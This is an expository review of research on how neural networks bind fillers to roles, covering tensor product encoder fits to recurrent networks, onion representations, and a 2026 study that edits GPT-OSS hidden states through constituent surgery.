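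The training text described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations such as *husband*, *mother* and *son*. It gave all 36 facts about half of the families but left out the 12 facts about mothers and fathers for the rest, which served as the test. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models of 206 million parameters each, varying the random seed and the *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps weights small. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all of them did badly on the omitted facts. With higher weight decay, some still failed, but others got nearly all of the omitted facts right.

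Kim and colleagues then compared three probes on families they had not used for fitting. The probes were an offset from subject to object, the affine map of Hernandez and colleagues, and RESCAL's score, sᵀM_r o, where s and o are the hidden states for the two names. A probe that recognised only the family and the relation would score one in three. In models without the curse, the RESCAL probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the other two stayed near or below one in three. The offset worked only for husbands and wives. In models with the curse, all three probes did poorly.

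RESCAL's score is bilinear in the subject and the object, not in the subject and the relation. It uses a separately fitted matrix for each relation, so it doesn't test whether the model multiplies a subject vector by a relation vector. The score also equals (M_rᵀs)·o, which compares a linear map of the subject with the object. The affine probe also maps the subject linearly, but its target is in the final layer and its map comes from Jacobians, whereas RESCAL's matrix is fitted to the names' hidden states in the same layer. The gap between the probes may therefore reflect what they predict and how Kim and colleagues obtained them, rather than whether the model uses a linear or a multiplicative code.

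They also tested whether operations on the matrices match operations on the relations. Transposing the matrix for *husband* gave a good matrix for *wife*, but the fitting method nearly guarantees this, because it uses the same hidden states on both sides and the table of wives is the table of husbands with rows and columns swapped. Composition is a better test because the fit does not guarantee the result. Multiplying the matrices for *mother* and *husband* gave a good matrix for *father*.

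In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues tested *model editing*, which changes a fact by adjusting some of a model's weights. They made 50 edits per model, each fine-tuning part of one layer on a single fact that gave a woman a different husband. Models with and without the curse both learned the new fact, but only those without it also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. Across models, the RESCAL probe's best accuracy predicted how well edits spread to such implied facts (R² = 0.939).

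That correlation doesn't establish that the bilinear structure makes edits spread. R² will be high whatever the cause if most models score either high on both measures or low on both, and weight decay might improve both independently. Kim and colleagues did not alter the structure to see whether edits would stop spreading. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the probe was most accurate. They take this to mean that an edit has to be made while the structure is still forming. They also caution that they have not looked for the structure in large pretrained models, whose training text is far less orderly than a list of family relations.

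## Recurrent networks that store sequences

A small network that copies strings of digits is easier to study than a language model, because the experimenter knows exactly what it has to store. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such tasks and introduced a method for testing whether the networks' hidden states are tensor product representations. Each network has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder receives only the encoder's final hidden state.

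### The tensor product encoder

The experimenter trains the network, freezes its weights and records its hidden state for each sequence. The experimenter then chooses a *role scheme*, a hypothesis about which role each digit fills. A *tensor product encoder* learns the filler vectors fᵢ, the role vectors rᵢ, W and b that minimize the squared error between a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, and the recorded hidden states. Finally, the experimenter feeds the encoder's output vectors to the network's own decoder, without further training. *Substitution accuracy* is the share of test sequences for which the decoder still gives the right output.

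Unlike a linear probe, the fit has to supply everything the decoder uses, in the form in which the decoder uses it.

McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes. For the sequence 3116 they assign the following roles.

| Role scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | both of the above | both | both | both |
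| Neighbours | start, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 6 | 1, end |
| Tree position | left | right-left-left | right-left-right | right-right |
| Bag of words | same role | same role | same role | same role |

The bag-of-words scheme amounts to a plain sum of digit vectors, so it serves as the test of additive composition.

### What the digit networks stored

McCoy and colleagues built networks that read and write in one direction, in both directions, or along the branches of a tree, and trained each kind five times. The data were 50,000 sequences of one to six digits, and each hidden state had 60 numbers. The table gives average accuracies for copying, in per cent.

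| Network | Network's own accuracy | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 99.9 | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Tree | 98.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 95.8 | 0.9 |
| Both directions | 83.4 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 12.8 | 0.6 |

For the first two kinds of network, one role scheme worked very well and a plain sum failed almost completely. None of the schemes tested worked for the networks that read and write in both directions. Their lower accuracy on the task does not seem to explain this, because networks with a one-directional encoder and a bidirectional decoder copied 94.9% of sequences correctly, yet the best fit to them reached only 40.0%. The failed fits do not show whether these networks use roles that nobody thought to try or do not use a tensor product at all.

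When McCoy and colleagues paired encoders with decoders of a different kind, the decoder mostly determined the roles. For a one-directional encoder with a tree decoder, tree positions fitted at 88.1% and left-to-right positions at 5.3%. The results for one-directional networks show that the task also mattered.

| Task | Output for 436513 | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
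|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 436513 | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 0.1 |
| Reverse | 315634 | 6.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.2 |
| Interleave the two ends | 433165 | 26.9 | 18.1 | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| Sort | 133456 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 89.2 |

Sorting digits requires information about which digits occurred and how often, but not where, and a plain sum of digit vectors (a bag of words) describes a sorting network's hidden states about as well as any other scheme. The same architecture used a product of fillers and roles when the task depended on order. Sorting networks with tree decoders were exceptions, with tree positions reaching 82% to 98% and the bag of words only 25% to 28%. So the decoder, as well as the task, can lead a network to store structure.

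These results exclude a plain sum for copying and reversing. An atomic code, with a separate vector for each of the 60 pairs of digit and position, remains possible because any digit could occur in any position and the fits held out no pairs. Some indirect evidence against an atomic code comes from the reversal task, where the encoder still reached 82% when each digit's vector had only three numbers. The ten digits then share three dimensions in every position, so 82% would be surprisingly high if the vectors for *7 in first place* and *7 in second place* were unrelated.

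Shortening the role vectors reduced accuracy more. Accuracy was 99% with role vectors of six numbers, 67% with five, 37% with four and 14% with three, although the filler vectors grew longer at the same time. With six positions, the role vectors need at least six numbers to be linearly independent, which Smolensky's theorem requires for exact unbinding. Without the matrix W, accuracy did not exceed 0.1% with any combination of vector lengths.

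### Comparing the binding operators

McCoy and colleagues also replaced the outer product with circular convolution and with the elementwise product, again using the network that reverses sequences.

| Binding operator | Length of vectors | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 24,000 |
| Outer product | 60 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 217,000 |
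| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% | 4,600 |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% | 1,500 |
| Elementwise product | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 4,600 |

With vectors of length 20, the comparison favours the outer product because it produces 400 inputs for W. The other two operators produce only 20, so their fits can vary along at most 20 of the hidden state's 60 dimensions. With vectors of length 60, the elementwise product does as well as the outer product using about 2% of the parameters.

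That result doesn't show that the network multiplies vectors entry by entry. With 60 entries, an elementwise product can give every pair of digit and position its own entry, which is enough to reproduce any code that adds up one vector per pair. The 6.6% for convolution probably comes from a failure of training, because the bidirectional scheme can imitate the right-to-left one by giving the same vector to all roles at the same distance from the end. McCoy and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

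### Sentence encoders that mostly ignored order

The same paper reports a very different result for four networks that other researchers had trained on English sentences. InferSent and SPINN learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought learned to predict neighbouring sentences, and a model from Stanford learned to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Each compresses a sentence into a single vector.

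These networks have no decoder to reproduce the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors and counted how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted vectors. For sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, the bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. Word order mattered more for inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

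| Sentence encoder | Agreement on inference, bag of words | Agreement, best structured scheme |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 71% | 77% |
| SPINN | 58% | 76% |
| Stanford sentiment model | 49% | 67% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% |

The gains from structure were 18 points for SPINN and the sentiment model, so McCoy and colleagues understate them by calling them modest. For Skip-thought, however, agreement was 37%, which is close to chance with three possible answers, and no scheme captured what its classifier used.

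A test with analogies also found some evidence that the networks represent word order. If roles are positions counted from the left, *I see now* minus *I see* leaves only "now in third place", and so does *you know now* minus *you know*. If roles are counted from the right, adding *now* changes the role of every other word, so the two differences no longer match. Errors were 24% to 44% of the typical distance between sentences on analogies that should hold for bidirectional roles, and larger, at 34% to 56%, on analogies that should hold for a bag of words.

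McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn structured representations only when the task requires them. The sorting networks are the best evidence for this, because they differed only in their task. The sentence encoders differ from the digit networks in size, data, design and vocabulary as well as training task, so the task is only one possible explanation for the difference in their representations. That explanation is plausible because other researchers had built a model that ignores word order and still does well on the inference task.

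### Learning the roles automatically

A poor role scheme limits a tensor product encoder, and for many tasks it isn't obvious what the roles should be. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduces an encoder that learns the roles. A second recurrent network reads the input and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors, and a penalty during training pushes the mixture towards a single role.

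They applied it to SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands into actions. For example, *jump opposite left* becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". The network they studied had a hidden state of 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of test commands correctly.

| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy on SCAN |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Neighbours | 44.00% |
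| Bag of words | 4.52% |
| Learned, mixtures allowed | 94.83% |
| Learned, one role per word | 92.44% |

For the last row, Soulos and colleagues gave each word its highest-weighted role and then fitted an ordinary tensor product encoder. The learner used only 16 of the 50 roles. The researchers inspected these roles and wrote 47 rules that correctly predict every role in 98.7% of commands. One role occurs only with the word *and*, and another only in commands with *after*, which reverses the order of the two actions. Many of the others mark positions, such as the last word before *after*, where *twice* or *thrice* would appear.

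Soulos and colleagues point out that the fitted formula is bilinear even though the network that produces the hidden states is not. The formula is bilinear once the roles are known, but assigning the roles is a complicated separate step. In a command with *after*, the role of the first word in the second half depends on whether that half ends with *thrice*. The roles therefore carry some information about other words, and replacing one word can change the roles of others. This makes them less independent of their fillers than positions in a string are. Soulos and colleagues suggest that such a convoluted scheme might explain why similar networks fail on SCAN commands unlike those in training, though they didn't test this.

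### Constituent surgery

High substitution accuracy shows that the decoder can use the fitted vector as a whole. To find out whether the parts also work separately, Soulos and colleagues replaced one word inside the network's real hidden state, an operation they call *constituent surgery*. To change *opposite* to *around* in role r, they computed

h′ = h + W((f_around − f_opposite) ⊗ r)

and gave h′ to the decoder. The constant b cancels. Where their rules said that the new word changes the roles of other words, they updated those bindings as well.

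In one example, they began with *run left twice after jump opposite right thrice*. They changed *run* to *look*, *jump* to *walk*, *left* to *right*, *twice* to *thrice* and *opposite* to *around*, keeping each edit in place while making the next. The decoder gave the correct actions after each edit. Accuracy across many commands stayed high after several edits in a row. They did not replace *and* or *after*, which would change the roles of much of the command.

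The edits therefore establish that the network uses the bindings, though they would work equally well on an atomic code.

### Storing position by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that do not give each position its own directions. They trained gated recurrent units, or GRUs, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU updates each entry of its hidden state by the rule

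new entry = (1 − z) · old entry + z · candidate

where the candidate depends on the current token and the previous state, and z is a *gate* between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 1, the new information replaces the old, and when it is near 0, the entry stays as it was.

When the hidden state has 1,024 entries, different gates close abruptly at different times, so different groups of entries store different tokens. This is close to having a slot for each position. When the hidden state has 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an *onion representation* because the decoder has to peel off the tokens one layer at a time.

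Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and store the first letter at full size and the second at a tenth.

| String | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) |
| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
| bb | (0, 1.1) |

These four points lie on a straight line, in the order shown. The first letter changes only once along the line, so a linear probe can read it with a single threshold. The second letter alternates between *a* and *b*, so no single threshold can separate its two values. The network can still recover the second letter by first removing the first. From (1, 0.1), the decoder outputs *a*, which has the larger entry. The network then receives *a* as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.1), so the decoder next outputs *b*.

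Csordás and colleagues tested three possible codes by editing the hidden state and checking whether the output changed as intended. For the first, they looked for a separate subspace for each position and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. For the second, they did the same for each pair of neighbouring tokens. For the third, the onion code, they added the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on the position. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

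| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence correctly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit by position subspace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit by pair subspace | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the position edits changed about half the tokens at once and the other two edits changed only one. But this difference can't explain the gap between 1% and 87% at size 64. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential change in scale with position, the onion edit's success rate fell to 21%.

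The same search method found position subspaces in small GRUs that did not receive their own previous outputs while decoding, so small size alone does not produce the onion code. This explains why McCoy and colleagues could fit ordinary positional roles to GRUs with only 60 entries, since their decoders also lacked this feedback. In the 64-entry networks with feedback, neither a linear probe nor a small non-linear network could read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time was about 98% accurate.

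The onion code's likely advantage is that it needs only 30 directions, used at different scales. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to fit in 64 dimensions. However, the network has to recover the tokens in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues say that such a code suits memorising a sequence but not general storage, and they did not look for it in transformers. They present it as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode *all* concepts as directions.

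### Whether tensor products answer the counterexample

Csordás and colleagues describe the hidden state as a sum of token vectors multiplied by scales. In their onion edit, the scale for a position is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the hidden state, so the code has the form

h ≈ Σ sⱼ ∘ eⱼ

where eⱼ is the vector for the token in position j, sⱼ is the list of scales for that position, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This is an elementwise product of a filler and a role, and therefore a linearly transformed TPR. The onion edit is constituent surgery with a different binding operator.

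The onion code has unusual role vectors. In the two-letter example, the roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.1, which are not linearly independent, so no linear map can unbind the letters exactly. The decoder still succeeds because there are only a few possible letters. The formula also explains why the onion edit works on large networks. If the scales of different entries shrink at different rates, the role vectors can approximate separate slots.

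Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products can capture the kind of structure Csordás and colleagues found. They fitted tensor product encoders to three kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs and LSTMs (another gated design), each trained to copy and to reverse sequences. Across the six conditions, substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and the fits captured 94% of the variance in the hidden states. Linear probes recovered nearly all the information in the networks without gates, but in the gated networks they were less accurate on tokens that the decoder outputs later.

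| Order in which the decoder outputs the token | GRU, copy | GRU, reverse | LSTM, copy | LSTM, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2nd | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 3rd | 99.9% | 98.4% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| 4th | 99.1% | 91.5% | 86.7% | 75.4% |
| 5th | 94.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 70.6% |
| 6th | 95.0% | 58.7% | 96.2% | 65.9% |

An onion code would produce roughly this pattern, since the token that comes out last lies beneath all the others, but the pattern does not prove that there is one. Zhang and McCoy trained the probes for only five passes through the data, and tokens stored at a small scale need large probe weights, which take longer to learn. The table understates what a linear probe can read, since one that they derived from the tensor product encoder reached 75.6% for the last token from the reversing LSTM, almost ten points better than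 the trained probe.

Zhang and McCoy's networks also had 256 entries and stored six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Csordás and colleagues, who used a harder task, found that only their networks with 48 or 64 entries relied on the onion code alone. Their networks with 256 entries already had linear subspaces for pairs of tokens. Zhang and McCoy therefore did not test the networks that make up the counterexample, and a tensor product encoder might not succeed on them. The encoder minimises squared error, so errors in tokens stored at a tiny scale add little to its loss, even though the decoder needs those tokens.

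The algebra shows that the onion code is a tensor product representation, so the code is no objection to tensor products. It still conflicts with the claim that every concept has its own direction, because *a in first place* and *a in second place* share a direction and differ only in length. A linear probe may be unable to tell which letter came second.

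## Tensor product fits to transformers and large language models

Unlike the recurrent networks above, a transformer could represent the order of a sequence through the arrangement of its hidden states. In August 2026, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky asked whether transformers also store roles and fillers inside single hidden states. They fitted tensor product encoders to small transformers and other small networks, then to seven large language models. They also edited the hidden states and tested whether the fits could predict combinations missing from the data.

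### Copying, reversing and interleaving

The small networks processed lists of one to six capital letters. Some learned to copy a list, some to reverse it, and some to interleave its two ends, so that QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. McCoy and colleagues trained each of four kinds of network ten times on each task: GRUs, *multi-layer perceptrons* (which pass the whole list through a fixed stack of layers at once), ordinary transformers, and a modified design they named the *bottleneck transformer*.

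In an ordinary transformer, each hidden state may hold just one letter and its position, which could be represented by adding a letter vector and a position vector, without a tensor product. The bottleneck transformer's decoder receives only the hidden state at the first letter, so the 64 numbers in that state have to hold the entire list.

All the networks learned their tasks almost perfectly. Bidirectional roles, which give each letter's position from both ends, fitted every combination of network and task. Substitution accuracy averaged 97.3% for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists and more than 99% for each of the other 11 combinations. The 2018 fits had failed on recurrent networks that read and write in both directions, and the new study did not retest them.

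A bag of words necessarily did poorly on all three tasks, because the tasks depend on order. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than bidirectional roles in all 12 cases, although there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles. Neighbour roles give AABAAA and AAABAA the same representation, but few lists have this problem. More generally, M between Q and Z gets the same vector in second place as in fifth. If a network stores letters by position, no choice of neighbour vectors can reproduce its hidden states. McCoy and colleagues take the result as evidence that a good fit needs the right roles, not just many of them.

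For networks that sort letters into alphabetical order, the bag of words fitted much better, as it had in 2018, but it wasn't the best scheme. Roles based on alphabetical rank fitted the perceptrons (97.9%) and ordinary transformers (87.1%) best, while neighbour roles fitted the GRUs (93.5%) and bottleneck transformers (97.9%) best. Bidirectional roles also beat the bag of words for most of the networks, which suggests that those networks record some of the original order even though the task doesn't require it.

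### What a full stop encodes

Lists of letters are much simpler than natural language. In *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (June 2025) still described the results for networks trained on natural language as only "promising". The 2026 study examines language models through a single token, the full stop.

In these models, each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first token whose hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. Earlier researchers had used the hidden states of punctuation marks to recover the preceding text and information about a sentence's truth and sentiment.

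McCoy and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the full stop at five depths in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. Language models have no built-in decoder for reconstructing the preceding words from this state, so the researchers trained a six-layer transformer to do so. They then fitted a tensor product encoder to the same hidden states and passed its output to the decoder, which had not been trained on such vectors.

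| Text before the full stop | Decoder's accuracy on real hidden states | Roles that fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | Mostly above 85% | Position from both ends |
| Sentences like *The spy helped the poet* | 100% | Subject, verb and object |
| Sentences with varied grammar | Mostly above 50% | Position from both ends |

The decoder got credit only if it produced every word correctly. On the simple sentences, it made no errors in any model with either the fitted vectors or the real ones. But these sentences can't separate grammatical roles from positions, because the subject is always the second word and the object is always the last.

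The varied sentences can distinguish positional roles from syntactic ones. They include passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, so words in the same position often have different grammatical functions. McCoy and colleagues found that bidirectional positions fitted substantially better than syntactic roles that trace the path from a word to the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb".

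This surprised them, because other researchers have found a good deal of syntax in language models. The decoder had to write the words in order, which might have favoured positional roles, so they trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Positional roles still fitted best. The full stop seems to store mainly a string of words, from which a decoder can work out the grammar, though other tokens may store more syntax.

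For the varied sentences, the decoder was often more accurate on the fitted vectors than on the real hidden states, even though it was trained only on the hidden states. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% on the fitted vectors and 71% on the hidden states. McCoy and colleagues infer that the hidden states contain a noisy tensor product representation, and that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, which the fitted vectors provide without the noise.

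The encoder also has the advantage of receiving the actual words and their positions, and its vector for each pair reflects 200,000 sentences. If GPT-OSS stores a word too faintly in one sentence for the decoder to read, the fit restores the word at its usual strength. So the improvement is good evidence that the decoder relies on a sum of pair vectors, but the fit can also contain information that is missing from the real hidden state, or at least hard to recover from it.

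### Replacing GPT-OSS's hidden states

A trained decoder can show what information a hidden state contains, but not whether the language model uses that information. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues replaced hidden states in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with fitted vectors while the model performed six tasks.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
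| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | A Python function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | *The spy helped the poet* | *The poet was helped by the spy* |
| Present tense | *The spy helped the poet* | *The spy helps the poet* |
| Question | *The spy would help the poet* | *Would the spy help the poet?* |

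The sentences in the last three tasks could also contain adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. With its own hidden states, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% of the examples in each of the other tasks.

The researchers fitted one encoder to each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They replaced the hidden state of every token in every layer, from the start of the problem to the end of the prompt, and the model then generated its answer from the replacements. They did not replace the hidden states of the instructions at the start of the prompt, because the instructions are the same for every problem in a task. The analysis took more than 3,000 GPU hours, so they ran it on only one model.

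They tried roles based on position and roles specific to the task, such as "subject noun" or "second letter in list x". For each kind, they compared fits in which a hidden state holds only its own token with fits in which it also holds every earlier token. In the version that did best, each role names both the filler's place and the place of the hidden state that stores it. At *helped* in *The spy helped the poet*, the predicted hidden state is

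W(the ⊗ r[subject article, verb] + spy ⊗ r[subject noun, verb] + helped ⊗ r[verb, verb]) + b

In the hidden state at *poet*, the role of *spy* is r[subject noun, object noun] instead. This lets a word affect different later words in different ways. In *The tall poet helped the spy*, for example, *tall* should matter more to *poet* than to *spy*.

With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the fitted vectors as on its own hidden states. The largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The fits with only one token per hidden state did worse, so GPT-OSS apparently combines several tokens in a hidden state. On the three language tasks, however, positional roles that included all earlier tokens did nearly as well as grammatical roles, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer the grammatical ones.

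The arithmetic result also narrows down where GPT-OSS can do the calculation. Each replacement vector is a sum with one term per token, so no term depends on two digits at once. If GPT-OSS still outputs −11 for the example, it must be able to combine the digits from these vectors while it generates the answer.

### Moving an adjective

Replacing every hidden state at once doesn't test whether the model uses the parts separately. To test that, McCoy and colleagues used constituent surgery, as Soulos had on the SCAN network. It worked almost perfectly on the letter networks with a single encoding vector. For full stops, the decoder was nearly as accurate on edited hidden states as on unedited ones. In GPT-OSS, they made 100 edits of each of 31 kinds across the six tasks, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

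Some edits replace a filler. If the input is −2 + 3 * −4 and the edit changes 3 to 8, the answer should change from −14 to −34. Other edits keep the filler and change its role.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an expression | Filler | 97.8% |
| Replace an element of a Python list | Filler | 99% |
| Replace the function that a program calls | Filler | 95% |
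| Swap two numbers in an expression | Role | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Role | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Role | 89.2% |

Take *The spy helped the clever poet*, and suppose the edit has to make GPT-OSS respond as if it had read *The clever spy helped the poet*. In the present-tense task, the answer should then be *The clever spy helps the poet*. The hidden state at *poet* contains a term for *clever* as an adjective of the object, which the edit replaces with a term for *clever* as an adjective of the subject:

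h′ = h + W(clever ⊗ (r[subject adjective, object noun] − r[object adjective, object noun]))

Since the tensor product is bilinear, the same difference between role vectors would move any other adjective. But the move also affects tokens other than *poet*. According to the role scheme, the hidden states should change as follows.

| Hidden state at | Change |
|---|---|
| *spy*, *helped* and the second *the* | Gains a term for *clever*, which would now come earlier in the sentence |
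| *clever* | Every term changes, because the place of this token is part of every role |
| *poet* and the full stop | *Clever* changes from object adjective to subject adjective |

McCoy and colleagues edit every hidden state that should change under their scheme, in every layer. The original transformer added position vectors to its word vectors, so a similar edit there might have altered only the position vectors. GPT-OSS has no position vectors because it encodes position by rotating other vectors inside its attention layers, so the edits must act on information about structure that the model learned.

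They also tried editing only the target token. This worked almost as well as the full edit for fillers, but the success rate dropped substantially for roles. A likely reason is that the adjective's own token is enough to identify the adjective, whereas information about which noun it describes is also stored at other tokens. After a local role edit, the hidden state at *poet* still has a term for an adjective of the object, and the one at *spy* has no adjective term. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS stores a token's identity mostly at that token and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

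Because positional roles fitted the language tasks almost as well as grammatical ones, the role edits might only have been changing a word's place in the string. Two sentences can separate these possibilities:

*The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian*

*The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian*

Moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from fifth position to eighth in both sentences, but the moves differ grammatically. In one sentence, *popular* moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object, while in the other it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If the edits changed only linear position, the vectors for one move should also work for the other.

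In four comparisons with prepositional phrases, the matching vectors succeeded at least 94% of the time and the swapped ones at most 7%. With relative clauses, the matching vectors succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the swapped ones ranged from 0% to 61%. GPT-OSS evidently uses grammatical structure in these tasks, although the edits to relative clauses may depend partly on word order.

### Predicting pairs that the fit has never seen

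All the results so far, including the edits, would also be possible with atomic pairs. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues used a *held-out pair test*. They left certain pairs, such as C in third place, out of the data for the fit, then used the fit to predict the hidden states for lists that contain those pairs.

The data used for the fit include C in other places and other letters in third place. They are enough to predict the representation of C in third place only if the network combines letters and places by a rule. The network was trained on every letter-place pair, so the test measures how it stores the pairs, not whether it can handle new ones.

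They compare the results with a generous baseline. Suppose the list is AMCDQW, and the data for the fit never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The baseline assumes that the decoder gets M, Q and W right and is given the other three letters, but not their order. Without systematic binding, it can only guess which of the 3! = 6 possible orders is correct. With n missing pairs, the baseline accuracy is therefore 1/n!. This is 100% for one missing pair, so only inputs with two or more can provide evidence of systematic binding. For two to five missing pairs, the baseline falls from 50% to 17%, 4% and 0.8%.

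Most of the letter networks stayed well above the baseline on average when several pairs were missing, although some varied a lot between runs. The exception was the ordinary transformer trained to interleave. The failed fit is hard to interpret, because its missing pairs involved A, C, D and F, and the same kind of fit had made no errors in a preliminary check where they involved B and E.

For full stops, all seven language models were well above the baseline, except for some first-layer results. In GPT-OSS, five of the six tasks passed and arithmetic failed. Preliminary checks for GPT-OSS, with two missing pairs and a 50% baseline, had suggested the same result.

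| Task | Ordinary fit | Fit with a penalty on vector size |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code execution | 93% | 100% |
| Passive | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Question | 100% | 100% |

The penalty encourages the encoder to leave whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors unused. With fewer dimensions, the encoder is less able to give each pair an unrelated vector and has to rely more on what pairs have in common. The penalty was essential for full stops. In the three models McCoy and colleagues used to choose its strength, accuracy with five missing pairs rose from 0% to between 86% and 90%.

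If the vectors for different pairs had nothing in common, no penalty setting would let the encoder predict the vector for a missing pair. But the penalty's large effect makes a failed test hard to interpret, because a different fit might have succeeded. Arithmetic has only a handful of digits, and the test removed several of them from each position, so the remaining data may not have been enough to work out the rule. GPT-OSS might also store digits less systematically than words.

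The successful fits rule out a purely atomic code for most of the networks and tasks, though McCoy and colleagues allow that a network might store some atomic pairs as well as composed ones. Where a hidden state holds several pairs, a sum of separate word and position vectors can't explain the results either. The evidence therefore favours a code that binds the members of each pair by some form of multiplication and adds the results, at least for full stops and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS.

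### What the fits take for granted

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles by hand so that they could study how a network represents structure without also having to discover what the structure is. In arithmetic, one role is "the second digit, which is negated, in an expression that so far contains a plus sign". In the language tasks, their parsing algorithm assigns the roles, whereas GPT-OSS has to do the parsing itself. The role-learning network that Soulos had built for SCAN might be a way to learn the roles instead of choosing them by hand.

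A successful fit may also include structure that the model does not represent. For example, bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that stores only left-to-right positions. The fits to GPT-OSS use the same roles in all 25 layers, although different layers probably store different things. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they are asking whether the networks use any tensor product representation, not which one. To identify the exact representation, a researcher would have to remove parts of a successful fit until its accuracy began to fall.

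In the fit to GPT-OSS, each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 50, which gives 5,000 products. Each hidden state has 2,880 numbers, so W has 14.4 million entries in each layer.

All the inputs came from templates or small grammars and used words that GPT-OSS treats as single tokens. A simple program could solve every task. The held-out tests on language models used even more rigid templates, so a word left out of one grammatical role was also absent from the corresponding position. The study does not establish how much of a hidden state a tensor product could explain in ordinary text, which contains idioms, ambiguity and half-regular patterns.

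The study also leaves open how the networks produce these codes. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to that of a biologist who describes a complete feather without studying how it grows.

McCoy and colleagues posted the study on 30 August 2026. They had released part of their code by then and promised the rest. The study's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, has no comments. Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products also explain why several other interpretability methods work, but their paper is not an independent check because McCoy is an author of both papers.

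### Symbols in the limit

*Eliminativism* holds that theories of the mind can do without symbols except as a rough description, and the success of neural networks might seem to support it. *Implementationalism*, which Fodor and Pylyshyn defended, holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer *limitivism*, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues don't specify the limit, but candidates include unlimited training, unlimited size and the absence of noise.

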